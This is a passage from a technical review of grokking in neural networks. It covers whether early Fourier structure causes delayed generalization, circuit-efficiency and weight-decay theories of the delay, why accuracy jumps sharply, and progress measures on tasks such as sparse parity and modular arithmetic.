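The reconstruction also worked at the moment of memorization with three other activation functions, with 79% to 100% accuracy. It failed with tanh, an S-shaped function, with 1% accuracy. The tanh networks generalized, but their phases matched the rule only up to half a turn. The reconstruction also failed on the finished tanh networks, so its failure at memorization is evidence of the method's limits more than evidence that those networks built up their solution late.

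### Does the early structure cause the later generalization?

Deleting the key frequencies from a saved copy of the model shows that the model relied on them at that point in training. It doesn't show that the circuit's growth at epoch 5,000 causes generalization at epoch 10,000. To test that, researchers have to change the circuit early in training and see what happens later.

Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, shows how easily such a test can go wrong. The paper's first version described neuron synchronization, in which many neurons settle on the same frequency, as a causal precursor of grokking. But the intervention behind this claim changed the weight decay after the neurons had synchronized, not the synchronization itself. Sivasankar has withdrawn the causal claim and the claim that synchronization is the earliest available predictor.

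The current version of Sivasankar's study is only observational. Sivasankar trained 180 two-layer transformers on nine tasks, with 20 random starts each, and 179 of them grokked. To measure synchronization, the study averages each neuron's activity over all questions with the same answer, finds the neuron's strongest frequency, and scores how many neurons agree. A network counts as synchronized once its score stays at or above 0.5 out of 1 for 500 steps.

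The clearest result comes from modular multiplication, where the right way to look for frequencies isn't obvious. Multiplying powers of a number adds their exponents, so listing the answers as successive powers turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. Sivasankar analyzed the same neuron activity in order by powers, in numerical order and in random orders. Synchronization appeared first in the order by powers in 59 of 60 networks. That order had an advantage because untrained networks already scored higher in it, but it still came first in at least 16 of 20 networks at each modulus when every ordering's score had to rise by the same amount.

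Synchronization came before grokking by an average of 1,960 steps at modulus 59, 1,237 at modulus 97 and 405 at modulus 113. However, memorization came before grokking in all 179 runs, and by a wider average margin than synchronization in every task. Anything that changes while a network fits its training data will come before grokking, so coming first is weak evidence of a cause. The evidence for restricted and excluded loss is stronger, because deletion experiments link them to the network's answers. Synchronization time was also a poor predictor of when a given network would grok, with a rank correlation of only 0.18 between the two times.

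Early structure is also not enough to produce generalization. When Swaroop mislabeled 30% of the training examples, the finished networks got 0.4% of held-out pairs right, but networks rebuilt from their frequencies and phases got 95.8%. Pearce and colleagues describe a small network, trained without weight decay, that began to generalize and then went back to memorizing while its embedding was still periodic.

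*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (Howe, 2026) is the most direct attempt to change the structure itself. Howe trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97, much like the network in the main run, and added a second term to the training loss that pulls the network's internal representations of certain pairs together and pushes the others apart. The form of this term stayed the same while the grouping varied. *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (Howe, 2026) tested more groupings. A run counted as generalizing if it reached 95% test accuracy within 50,000 epochs.

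| Pairs grouped by | Runs that generalized |
|---|---|
| No grouping (ordinary training) | 10 of 10 |
| Same a + b | 22 of 30 |
| Same a − b | 14 of 15 |
| Same pair in swapped order, (a, b) and (b, a) | 15 of 15 |
| Same size band, such as a in the 20s and b in the 50s | 1 of 15 |
| Random groups | 0 of 20 |

Grouping by a − b is wrong for an addition task, but it needs the same sines and cosines of a and b, combined differently. Networks trained with it nearly always generalized, though no faster than usual. The size bands are a sensible pattern that a network can learn, but periodic waves represent it poorly, and those runs almost never generalized. Generalization seems to depend on whether the extra demand is compatible with the Fourier circuit's building blocks.

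When Howe applied the a + b grouping for only the first 2,000 epochs, all 10 runs generalized, with a median speedup of 2.7 times over runs from the same random starts without it. Applying it from epoch 2,000 to 4,000 instead gave a speedup of 2.1 times. Structure that the network acquires early can therefore shorten the delay before generalization, even long after the grouping is removed.

Howe concludes that the delay is the time the right structure takes to form, but the results don't quite support that. The a + b grouping made generalization less reliable than ordinary training, and when Howe applied it throughout, the median speedup at the best setting was only 1.25 times. Howe attributes the failures to the extra term's side effect of making the weights two to three times larger overall.

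The size of the weights by itself affects the delay. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) held the overall size of a network's weights fixed during training and found that the time to grok grew exponentially with that size, by about 19-fold over the range they tested. They saw Fourier structure strengthen as the weights shrank, but did not manipulate that structure and made no causal claim about it.

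Howe tried to separate the effect of weight size from that of structure by copying the weight sizes from the a + b runs onto ordinary training. None of the 15 runs generalized, so larger weights can't explain the successes. But when Howe held the weights at the best size, ordinary training was as fast as training with the grouping. The grouping helped by keeping training fairly fast when the weights were too large. Each additional 10 units of weight size slowed ordinary training by a factor of at least 31, and training with the grouping by a factor of 1.22.

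The same ambiguity affects *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), which changed the architecture to keep internal representations on a sphere, a shape that suits the circles of the Fourier circuit. Networks with this constraint generalized more than ten times sooner. But the constraint also stops a network from using the length of its representations to store training examples, so the speedup could come from hindering memorization as much as from helping the circuit.

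In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) obstructed the structure to test whether generalization would come later. They measured how evenly a network's internal activity spreads over the available directions, on a scale from 0 (one direction) to 1 (all directions equally). In all 10 of their runs, this measure fell below about 0.61 before the network generalized, by an average of 1,020 steps. In five replication runs, the measure fell as the match with Fourier structure rose, with a correlation of −0.82.

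Mixing representations during training prevented this concentration of activity and delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps, though the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044). When the team also matched the size of the weights to that of undisturbed runs, the delay was about 8,300 steps and the evidence was much stronger (p = 0.00005). A change in weight size therefore doesn't explain the delay. However, mixing disrupts all concentration of activity, including any unrelated to Fourier frequencies, and the team does not claim to have shown a fully causal relationship. In networks without attention, activity concentrated in the same way but grokking did not follow.

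## Why does test accuracy jump if the circuit grows steadily?

A network that answers every training question correctly still has a small training loss, and gradient descent can always lower it a little further by raising the margins. Higher margins need larger weights, but weight decay shrinks the weights at every step. Training keeps changing the network until these two effects balance. With plain gradient descent, this amounts to minimizing

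training loss + (λ/2) × (sum of squared weights).

Memorized answers and the Fourier circuit can give the same training loss, so the second term decides between them.

### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, built a theory of grokking on this idea. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. In their account, grokking happens when a memorizing circuit and a general one can each fit the training data, and the general one is more efficient but slower to learn. Training finds the memorizing circuit first. Once the general circuit starts to form, strengthening it and weakening the memorizing one lowers the total loss, and test performance improves as training does both.

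To check that these conditions are enough, they simulated the competition with two fixed lookup tables in place of learned circuits. The general table had the right answer to every question, while the memorizing table had the right answers to the training questions and confident wrong answers to the test questions. Gradient descent adjusted only how strongly each table contributed to the output. The general table began to grow noticeably around step 2,500, then replaced the memorizing one, and test loss fell late. When they made the general table less efficient, it never grew. When both tables learned equally fast, test loss fell along with training loss.

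The simulation also shows why the replacement can be complete. In a simple ReLU network with κ layers, multiplying every weight by a constant multiplies the logits by that constant to the power κ. A circuit that produces a margin m therefore needs squared weights proportional to m^(2/κ). Suppose the memorizing circuit needs weights twice as large as the general one for the same output, and the network needs a total margin of 12. With κ = 1, the squared weights are proportional to m² for the general circuit and 4m² for the memorizing one, and their total is smallest when the general circuit provides 9.6 of the margin and the memorizing circuit 2.4. With κ = 3, even a small contribution from the memorizing circuit needs large squared weights, and the total is smallest when the general circuit provides all 12. Varma and colleagues proved that both outcomes can occur in their model, depending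 on κ.

The theory also explains why the general circuit is more efficient. A memorizing circuit has to store something extra for nearly every new training example, so it needs larger weights as the training set grows. The Fourier circuit already gives the right answer to new examples, so it needs no change. Memorizing should therefore be more efficient with very few examples and less efficient with many, and the two circuits are equally efficient at a critical dataset size in between.

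Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113 with one-layer transformers. To measure memorization alone, they trained networks on random labels, which leave nothing to generalize. For the same logits, these networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew. Networks that relied almost entirely on the Fourier circuit needed weights of the same size regardless of dataset size. Both results matched the theory. However, efficiency varied a lot between random starts, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than the generalizing ones. The researchers suggest that some choices of key frequencies are more efficient than others.

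The theory also led them to predict that grokking could be reversed, which they call ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until the networks generalized perfectly, then continued training on a small subset. Below the critical size, memorizing again requires smaller weights than generalizing, so test accuracy should collapse even though the subset contains no new examples. As predicted, accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero over a narrow range of subset sizes. The strength of weight decay should not affect where this happens, because stronger decay increases the penalty on both circuits in the same proportion. The accuracy curves for different strengths almost overlapped.

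According to the theory, a network trained near the critical dataset size can end up with a mixture of the two circuits and middling test accuracy, which the researchers call semi-grokking. They trained networks from 10 random starts at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, about 12% to 16% of all pairs. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly ended in semi-grokking, and the one they show in detail reached 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs, or rose in several steps, before generalizing fully.

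Ungrokking is the strongest evidence for the theory, because the researchers predicted that test accuracy would collapse and that the collapse would not depend on weight decay. Semi-grokking is weaker evidence, since the theory was also consistent with each network settling on one circuit. The theory assumes that the general circuit is slow to learn, and Varma and colleagues list why it is slow as an open question.

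### How long the delay lasts

With learning rate η and weight decay λ, a weight with no gradient shrinks to about 37% of its size in 1/(ηλ) steps. Several theories derive the length of the delay from this timescale.

The simplest setting is ridge regression, which fits a linear formula to data with a penalty on large weights. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that it can show the whole pattern of early fitting, long failure on new data and eventual success. In their set-up, a model with m adjustable weights learns from n examples, with m much larger than n. The examples constrain at most n independent directions in the space of weights. In those directions, the error shrinks at every step by a factor of at most

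1 − ημ/n − ηλ,

where μ measures how firmly the examples fix the direction they constrain least. In the remaining directions, the examples have no influence, and the random starting weights shrink only by the factor 1 − ηλ. The training error depends only on the constrained directions and disappears quickly. The test error depends on all of them and has to wait for weight decay.

Let t₁ be the last step at which the training error is at least ε, and t₂ the first step at which the test error is at most c. With high probability,

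t₁ ≤ n ln(A/ε) / (2ημ) and t₂ ≥ ln(B) / (4ηλ),

where A and B depend on the starting weights, the data and the true formula (B also depends on c), but not on λ. Halving the weight decay therefore doubles the lower bound on t₂ and leaves the bound on t₁ alone. The researchers also derived sharper bounds for random Gaussian data. For their default settings (n = 100, m = 1,000, η = 1, λ = 0.0001 and a threshold of 0.01 for both errors), those bounds put t₁ below roughly 1,500 steps and t₂ above roughly 12,000. In their experiments, the measured times changed with the settings as the formulas predict.

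The proof requires enough examples, large starting weights and weak decay, and it assumes that the true answers follow a linear formula with no noise. It also covers a case in which the right answer to every question is zero, so the model has no pattern to discover. In that case, the model fails on new data only because its random starting weights have not yet decayed. A long plateau can therefore occur without a circuit forming, so the plateau alone is not evidence of a growing circuit. That evidence has to come from measurements such as restricted and excluded loss.

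*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) uses the same unit of time to set an upper bound on the delay. It assumes that the training gradient is tiny once the network has memorized, so the sum of squared weights is multiplied by about (1 − ηλ)² at each step. That assumption can't hold for the whole plateau in the main run of Nanda and colleagues, where ηλ was 0.001. At that rate, the sum of squared weights would have fallen by a factor of about 9 million over the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, leaving weights too small to produce confident answers. The gradient must have been counteracting the decay of many of the weights for most of that time.

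Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, allow for this in a more general theory. They study gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps:

dw/dt = −∇F(w) − λw,

where w is the full list of weights and F is the training loss. When λ is very small, training has two stages. At first, weight decay is negligible and the weights move to a point where the training loss can't fall any further. In a large network, such points usually form a connected surface, like the floor of a long valley. At times of order 1/λ, the weights begin to drift along the valley floor. If s = λt is the slowed-down time, the drift follows

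dw/ds = −P(w),

where P keeps only the part of w that points along the floor. The gradient cancels the rest. The training loss therefore stays the same while the weights get as small as the valley allows.

They illustrate the drift by training a model on half the entries of a 20 × 20 table generated from three underlying patterns. The model fits those entries by about time 1, but it uses ten patterns. The seven extra patterns start to fade at about time 100, and by about time 10,000 the model has recovered the whole table.

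Boursier and colleagues note that their theorem concerns only optimization and does not imply that test loss improves during the drift, although smaller weights often go with better generalization. The theorem also excludes classification tasks in which the network can get every training question right, such as modular addition with the usual loss. This is because, without weight decay, the margins in these tasks grow forever and the weights never settle.

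A theory that does cover classification comes from Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*. They consider networks whose starting weights are larger than normal by a factor α. With large weights, tiny changes in the direction of the weights are enough to change the outputs and fit the training data. The network therefore behaves like a linear model whose features were fixed at random at the start, a condition known as the kernel regime. Meanwhile, weight decay shrinks the weights in proportion to αe^(−λt). They return to normal size when

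t = (ln α) / λ,

and after that, tiny changes are no longer enough. The network has to reorganize its weights, and it moves towards a solution with a large margin for the size of its weights. Lyu and colleagues proved that the change is sharp. For any small fraction c, the network is still in the kernel regime at time (1 − c)(ln α)/λ but has reached the new kind of solution by (1 + c)(ln α)/λ. Raising α from 100 to 10,000 doubles the wait.

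The proof assumes smooth networks, which excludes ReLU, and it holds only in the limit as α grows and λ shrinks together. It guarantees that the late solution meets a necessary condition for the largest margin, but the solution may not have the largest margin. The late solution is also not always better. Lyu and colleagues built a classification task that suited the early solution. In what they call misgrokking, the network reached 100% test accuracy, then fell to nearly 50%, which is chance for two classes.

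They also trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer on addition modulo 97, with η = 0.002 and λ = 0.0001, so 1/(ηλ) is 5 million steps. Training accuracy reached 100% within a million steps, and test accuracy jumped at around 10 million, about twice 1/(ηλ). In the main run of Nanda and colleagues, 1/(ηλ) is 1,000 steps, and the jump came after about ten times that. The theories seem to get the scale of the delay right, but they don't predict the exact multiple of 1/(ηλ) for a particular network.

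*Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the symmetry of the task to explain why the early solution does so badly on modular addition in particular. A model in the kernel regime relies on a measure of similarity between questions that is fixed before it sees any data. The numbers are arbitrary symbols to the network, so the task would be just as hard if they were relabeled, and one fixed measure can't suit every relabeling. The paper proves that any such model fails unless it trains on at least a constant fraction of all possible examples, however large the modulus p. Networks that fit the training data with small weights need a much smaller fraction, on the order of p^(−1/3) for the usual version of the task, ignoring logarithmic factors.

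Their networks had one hidden layer with a squaring function, and the features barely changed until the networks had fitted the training data, then changed drastically. Smaller starting weights shortened the delay and could remove it. But Xu and colleagues note that the proof doesn't show that gradient descent reaches the solution with small weights, although the experiments suggest it does.

### Grokking without weight decay

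Power and colleagues did their million-step run without weight decay, so weight decay can't be the whole explanation. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their theory. They suspect that gradient descent also favours efficient circuits, and that the speed of the transition depends on the sum of the two effects.

In classification, there is good reason to think that a network would eventually generalize even without weight decay. Gradient descent keeps increasing the margins after the network has fitted the data, and mathematicians have shown that for a broad class of networks this slowly leads towards solutions with a large margin relative to the size of their weights. Lyu and colleagues repeated their modulo 97 experiment without weight decay (λ = 0), raising the learning rate as the loss fell to keep training from almost stopping. Test accuracy still rose from about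 0% to 100%, but gradually, as training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps, went from 10^100 to 10^10,000. At any realistic fixed learning rate, the network would never have reached 100%.

Computer arithmetic may add another obstacle. According to Xu and colleagues, Prieto and colleagues found in 2025 that networks without regularization fail to grok because of rounding errors. With the 32-bit numbers common in machine learning, the calculated loss on a question becomes exactly zero once the margin reaches about 20. The gradient from that question then disappears, along with its slow pressure towards a better solution. This may be why Nanda and colleagues could not get their networks to grok without regularization.

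Other pressures can take the place of weight decay. Lyu and colleagues describe a case with random noise added to the training labels at every step. The noise moves the weights along the valley floor towards flatter regions, where small changes in the weights matter less, and the model generalizes long after it has fitted the data. Lin and Wang studied a task in which a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values replaced weight decay, and briefly increasing the penalty made generalization come earlier. Boursier and colleagues say that, as far as they know, grokking can't occur in regression without weight decay. The label-noise case is regression, so their claim seems to hold only for plain gradient descent.

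In the model studied in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), the delay before generalization can persist without weight decay, but regularization determines whether the model can reach a given level of test performance at all. Weight decay is probably one of several pressures towards a general solution, and the one that most reliably produces a sharp transition within a practical number of steps.

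### How a steady rise in the margin produces a jump

Accuracy doesn't register a rise in the margin until the margin becomes positive. A toy calculation, not fitted to any real network, shows how much this matters. Suppose the Fourier circuit gives the right answer a lead of g over the wrong ones on every question. The memorizing solution adds random noise to each of the 112 wrong answers, independently, with a Gaussian distribution of standard deviation s. The network is right when none of the 112 noise values is larger than g, so

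accuracy = Φ(g/s)^112,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a Gaussian value lies less than x standard deviations above its mean.

| Lead of the right answer | Accuracy | Average loss if s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| g = 1s | about 0% | 4.2 |
| g = 2s | 8% | 3.3 |
| g = 3s | 86% | 2.3 |
| g = 4s | 99.6% | 1.5 |
| g = 5s | over 99.9% | 0.8 |

If g rises at a constant rate, nothing seems to happen until it reaches about 2s, and most of the improvement comes in the next stretch. Accuracy goes from 10% to 90% while g grows by only about half, from 2.05s to 3.11s. The jump is steep because the right answer has to beat all 112 wrong ones at once. With a single wrong answer, accuracy would start at 50% and rise more evenly, to 84% at g = 1s and 98% at 2s. (For small g, the toy accuracy is below the 1 in 113 of random guessing, because the right answer has no noise of its own.)

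Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued more generally in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that all-or-nothing scoring explains why many abilities seem to appear suddenly as language models get larger. Suppose an answer has ten parts and counts as correct only if every part is right. If the chance of getting each part right rises from 80% to 90% to 99%, the score rises from 11% to 35% to 90%. A score that gave partial credit would show steady improvement.

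The same effect appears in theoretical work on grokking. In linear regression, predictions are closer to or further from the truth rather than simply right or wrong. According to Lyu and colleagues, Levi and colleagues defined accuracy as the share of predictions within a small error and proved that the linear model shows a sharp transition under this definition.

Graphs of grokking can also make the jump look more sudden, because they commonly plot training steps on a logarithmic axis. In the ridge regression model with η = 1 and λ = 0.0001, the error from the directions that the data don't constrain falls by the same percentage at every step. In the case where every right answer is zero, it falls by 18% over the first 1,000 steps and by a factor of nearly 500 million over the first 100,000. On a logarithmic axis, this steady decay looks like a long plateau followed by a cliff. The axis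 can't explain the jump in the main run of Nanda and colleagues, however, because cleanup took about 4,600 of the 40,000 epochs and would look steep on an ordinary axis too.

### What the threshold leaves unexplained

In the toy calculation, accuracy jumps while the average loss falls fairly steadily, by about 0.7 to 1.0 for each increase of s in the lead. In the main run, however, the test loss and the sum of squared weights both dropped suddenly, and the Gini coefficient rose steeply. None of these three quantities has a threshold at a margin of zero, so part of the transition was abrupt inside the network, and a smoother score would not have removed it.

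The toy calculation can allow for this if the noise changes as well as the lead. Suppose g stays fixed at 2s and the gradient stops maintaining the weights that produce the noise. With ηλ = 0.001, weight decay halves those weights in about 700 steps. If the noise halves with them, the lead becomes four standard deviations, and accuracy rises from 8% to 99.6% without any growth in the Fourier circuit. In a real network, the logits depend on several layers of weights multiplied together, so the noise could fall even faster.

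The form of the loss suggests why this support might disappear quickly. When the wrong answers are tied, the gradient from a training question is approximately proportional to e^(−margin). Each additional unit of margin from the Fourier circuit cuts that gradient by a factor of 2.7, and three units cut it by a factor of 20. Weight decay keeps shrinking the memorizing weights at the same rate, so a modest gain in the circuit can leave little gradient to maintain them. This is an inference from the loss formula. Testing it would require tracking the gradient on the memorizing weights during cleanup.

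Varma and colleagues offer a different reason, that modular addition has no circuits between an inefficient kind that is quick to learn and an efficient kind that is slow to learn. The network switches from the first kind to the second. They also found that accuracy changes sharply with the relative strength of the two circuits, as the toy calculation would suggest. This sensitivity is one reason semi-grokking was so hard to produce.

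Lin and Wang's results on the odd-or-even task show that the share of hidden progress can be small. Their networks reached perfect training accuracy early and stayed on the plateau for thousands of epochs, but restricted loss, adapted to the task, began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss. The overall size of the weights stayed within about 4% of its value at the start of the plateau, so a steady decline in their size can't explain the delay in that task. The threshold in accuracy can't explain a change that appears in restricted loss and test loss at almost the same time.

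Larger models trained on varied data may behave differently. Varma and colleagues point out that performing well on language, for example, requires many circuits, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, which probably differ widely in efficiency and learning speed. Their explanation of the sharp transition relies on a gap between two clusters of circuits, and with many circuits in between, that gap may not exist.

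## Do other tasks show the same early build-up, and can it be measured without knowing the answer?

Researchers could calculate restricted and excluded loss during the plateau only because they had already worked out how a finished network solved the task. These measures don't help with a network whose solution is unknown. For such a network, researchers need a measure they can define before they see the result. It also has to change well before test accuracy does, and to behave differently in networks that never generalize.

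### Sparse parity

Barak and colleagues introduced the idea of a progress measure for a puzzle called sparse parity. Each input is a string of n values, each +1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of the values at k hidden positions. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible triples of positions. A guessed triple with two correct positions gives the right answer exactly half the time, the same as a triple with none correct. Since partial knowledge doesn't improve accuracy, blind search seems like the only way to solve the puzzle.

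In the main experiments, the network saw new random strings at every step, so it had nothing to memorize. Its error stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped quickly. Networks trained on a small, fixed set with some weight decay grokked the same puzzle. Blind search doesn't fit the results. Its first success is more likely to come on the first try than on any other single try, yet none of a million runs succeeded near the start. Blind search should also get faster in proportion to the network's width, but beyond a certain width the time to success stopped falling.

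The network can do better than blind search because, from the first step, the gradient contains a faint signal about which positions are relevant. For a single ReLU neuron with all weights equal to 1 and 49 positions, two of them relevant, one example changes each relevant weight by 0.057 (times the learning rate), averaged over all strings, and each irrelevant weight by only 0.0012. Noise hides this difference at first, because any single string contributes +1, −1 or 0. If the weights stay close to their starting values, the signal on a relevant weight after t examples is about 0.057t and the noise is about 0.7√t. The signal exceeds the noise after about 150 examples, and after 10,000 the signal is about 570 and the noise about 70. The signal is weaker when more positions are relevant, and with k relevant positions out of n, the number of examples needed to detect it grows roughly as n^(k−1).

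This reasoning led Barak and colleagues to track the largest change in any single weight since the start of training. A steady push makes it grow in proportion to training time t, while noise alone makes it grow like √t. In their plots it was clearly distinguishable from noise while loss and accuracy were still flat. Researchers can calculate it without knowing which positions matter, so it comes closer than restricted loss to a measure that works without the answer. However, the argument for it depends on how gradients behave in this particular puzzle.

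They also proved that an idealized network must have a long plateau. It divides the n positions into k equal blocks, each containing one relevant position, computes a weighted sum over each block, and multiplies the sums together. Training follows the gradient averaged over all strings, in infinitely small steps. If T(e) is the time at which the error first falls to e, then for k of at least 3,

T(0.49) / T(0) ≥ 1 − O((n/k)^(1 − k/2)).

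As n grows, the share of training that the network spends with an error above 49% approaches 100%.

The reason is that each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights. With k = 3 and all weights starting at 1, this gives dv/dt = v², so v = 1/(1 − t), and training ends at t = 1. The irrelevant weights never move. For three blocks of 1,000 positions each, the formula for the error gives approximately these accuracies:

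| Share of training time elapsed | Each relevant weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 50.01% |
| 90% | 10 | 50.8% |
| 95% | 20 | 55% |
| 98% | 50 | 85% |
| 99% | 100 | 99.8% |

The relevant weights double in the first half of training, while accuracy changes by a hundredth of a percentage point. The weights grow continuously but far from steadily. They take 90% of the training time to grow from 1 to 10 and another 9% to reach 100, so even a researcher who knew which weights to plot would see a curve that turns sharply upward near the end.

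The plateau also depends on the network. Barak and colleagues found that in very wide networks with a polynomial activation function, the error fell from the beginning, with no plateau.

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, studied networks that grokked sparse parity and found two largely separate groups of neurons. A large group that generalizes poorly dominates the network's answers before the jump, and a small group dominates afterwards. The small group's weights grow rapidly while the other neurons' weights slowly shrink. This resembles the competition between circuits that Varma and colleagues described, but it is weaker evidence of an early build-up because Merrill and colleagues tie the small group's rapid growth to the jump itself.

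### A learner without gradient descent

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, showed that grokking doesn't require a neural network. They used a kernel machine, which answers a new question by measuring its similarity to the training examples. A kernel machine can't learn new features by itself, so they combined it with a procedure called a Recursive Feature Machine, which repeats three steps:

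1. Fit the kernel machine to the training data exactly.
2. Find the input directions that affect its outputs most. For each training example, calculate the matrix J of gradients of the outputs with respect to the inputs, then average J × Jᵀ over all examples.
3. Rescale the inputs so that those directions count for more, and return to step 1.

The training loss was zero in every round, and the procedure used neither gradient descent nor weight decay. On arithmetic modulo 61, test accuracy stayed near zero for about eight rounds and then rose sharply to 100%. Test loss was flat over the same eight rounds, even when measured only on the output for the right answer. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain this jump, because the loss can improve before the answers become correct. Weight decay can't explain it either, though it could still be the driver of grokking in neural networks.

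The averaged matrix from step 2, however, changed from the start. In the finished machine, the part that links a to b is close to circulant. Each row of a circulant matrix is the row above shifted by one place, so an entry depends only on a − b. The team also uses the word for rows that shift the other way, where an entry depends only on a + b. Circulant matrices become diagonal under a Fourier transform, and the team proved that in one idealized case a kernel machine with circulant features carries out the Fourier method exactly.

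The team tracked the build-up with two measures. Circulant deviation is the variation along the matrix's diagonals divided by the matrix's overall size, so it is zero for a perfect circulant. Alignment is the cosine similarity between the current matrix and the final one. Both improved almost linearly while test loss and accuracy were flat.

Neither measure would have helped a researcher who didn't know the answer. Mallinar and colleagues call such measures "a posteriori", unlike training loss, test loss and accuracy, which anyone can calculate at any time. Circulant deviation requires knowing that the solution is circulant, and for multiplication the pattern appears only when the numbers are in order of successive powers, which few people would think to try. Alignment requires no theory of the solution, but it does require the finished model. It also can't warn that a model is about to generalize,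 because it compares each run with its own final state and so reaches 1 even in a run that never generalizes.

The team also classes the measures of Nanda and colleagues and of Barak and colleagues as a posteriori. That is fair for restricted loss and for the gradient signal in sparse parity, which requires knowing the relevant positions, but it seems less fair for the largest change in a weight.

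To test whether circulant structure is enough for generalization, the team transformed the inputs with random circulant matrices before training. Ordinary kernel machines generalized on these inputs and did better than the recursive ones that had to learn the structure. Neural networks trained on 17.5% of the pairs reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred epochs, compared with more than 3,000 without the transformation. This is stronger evidence than the early appearance of the structure alone, because the researchers supplied the structure themselves.

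The early signal was weaker in the neural networks the team trained normally. The measures started improving 5 to 10 epochs before test loss did. On addition and subtraction, circulant deviation was slow to start improving.

### Changing features under a flat training loss

Training loss is the easiest quantity for developers to watch, but it can be almost useless for tracking generalization. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons to add modulo 31, using 768 of the 961 pairs. From update 4,500 to 12,000, the network in each of the 20 runs answered every training pair correctly, and its highest training loss was only 6.3% to 7.8% above its lowest. Over the same updates, accuracy on the held-out pairs rose from zero to between 92% and 98%.

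The training loss stayed at about 1.5, which corresponds to a typical probability of 22% on the right answer. That is enough to be correct when 30 other answers share the rest. Once the network gets every training answer right, the loss measures only its confidence, which can stay the same while the way it computes the answers changes.

The flat loss depended on an unusual optimizer that moves the weights a fixed distance at every update, however small the gradient. When Kumar and Sankaranarayanan replaced part of it with a more ordinary rule in deeper networks, the networks still generalized, but their training loss kept falling. They also proved that a flat loss, improving features and late generalization can occur together, though only from specially constructed starting weights.

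To see what was changing, they used two measures of the hidden neurons. The Fourier fraction is the share of the neurons' variation that depends only on a + b. They calculate it by averaging each neuron's output over all pairs with the same sum, subtracting the neuron's overall average, and dividing the variance of the result by the neurons' total variance. A score of 1 would mean that the neurons respond only to the sum.

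Even an ideal network can score well below 1. A neuron that squares cos(wa) + cos(wb) produces

1 + ½cos(2wa) + ½cos(2wb) + cos(w(a + b)) + cos(w(a − b)).

Ignoring the constant, the four waves have variances of 1/8, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/2. Only the third depends on the sum alone, so it accounts for a fraction of 0.5/1.25, or 0.4, of the total variance. In the 20 runs, this fraction rose from about 0.02 to about 0.12 during the window.

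The second measure, the refit, tests whether the hidden neurons already contain enough information to answer new questions. At each saved copy of the network, the researchers discard the output layer and fit a new one by ridge regression. Let H be the table of hidden-neuron outputs on the training pairs, and T the table of right answers. The new output weights B minimize

‖HB − T‖² + τ‖B‖²,

where the researchers fixed the rule for the penalty τ in advance. They score the new layer on the held-out pairs but never put it into the network, so training continues as before.

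In every run, the refit first scored 90% at update 6,500. The network itself reached 90% at least 3,100 updates later, between updates 9,631 and 11,665. For most of the rise, the hidden neurons could already support correct answers, but the network's own output layer was not yet using them well.

Unlike restricted loss, the refit requires no knowledge of sines, cosines or key frequencies, only some held-out questions with known answers, which developers usually have. The test was also fairly strict, because the researchers chose the training settings and the window using held-out accuracy in earlier runs and fixed both before starting the 20 new runs.

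The result is harder to reproduce in other networks. In single-layer networks at modulus 47 and above, no run met the researchers' stricter joint criterion, because some training pairs stayed wrong. In one-layer transformers like the one in Nanda and colleagues' main run, the refit lagged behind the network in every run. The refit treats all 56 frequencies equally, but the transformer's final representation contained only 7 to 13 of them.

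Limiting the refit to the eight strongest frequencies put it ahead of the transformer again, by a median of about 700 updates. The researchers could pick the eight from training data alone, but they had to know that the solution was made of frequencies. Keeping only those eight frequencies in the transformer's output gave about the same lead. The filter probably worked by removing memorized answers, much as restricted loss does.

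All 20 of the main runs generalized, so they don't show how often the refit would raise a false alarm. False alarms seem possible, because networks rebuilt from the frequencies and phases of Swaroop's mislabeled networks did well on new questions that the originals got almost entirely wrong.

### Parity matching, where the warning comes late

The clearest counterexample to an early build-up is Lin and Wang's odd-or-even task, where restricted loss fell only about 50 epochs before test loss. The numbers run from 0 to 47, and the right answers form a checkerboard in a 48 × 48 table, so restricted loss is easy to adapt by keeping only the network's average output and the part of its output that matches the checkerboard.

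In all four runs tested this way, the plateau lasted at least 5,000 epochs, so the warning came no earlier than the last 1% of the plateau. Excluded loss did no better, because it kept falling and rose again only around the time of generalization. The checkerboard's share of the activity in the last hidden layer stayed near zero until about the same time.

Lin and Wang knew the exact solution to this task, so the failure can't be due to not knowing the answer. They suggest that weight decay and the gradient roughly balanced each other for most of the plateau, until weight decay began to dominate.

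The analysis covered only the minority of runs with a long plateau and a rapid rise in accuracy. Internal change may be most abrupt in these runs, so the results may exaggerate how common abrupt change is. Even so, the runs show that a plateau can last thousands of epochs while these measures detect almost no growth in the final solution. Something was changing, however, because about 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 90%, brief changes to weight decay began to have an orderly effect on when the model generalized.

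### Measures that apply to any task

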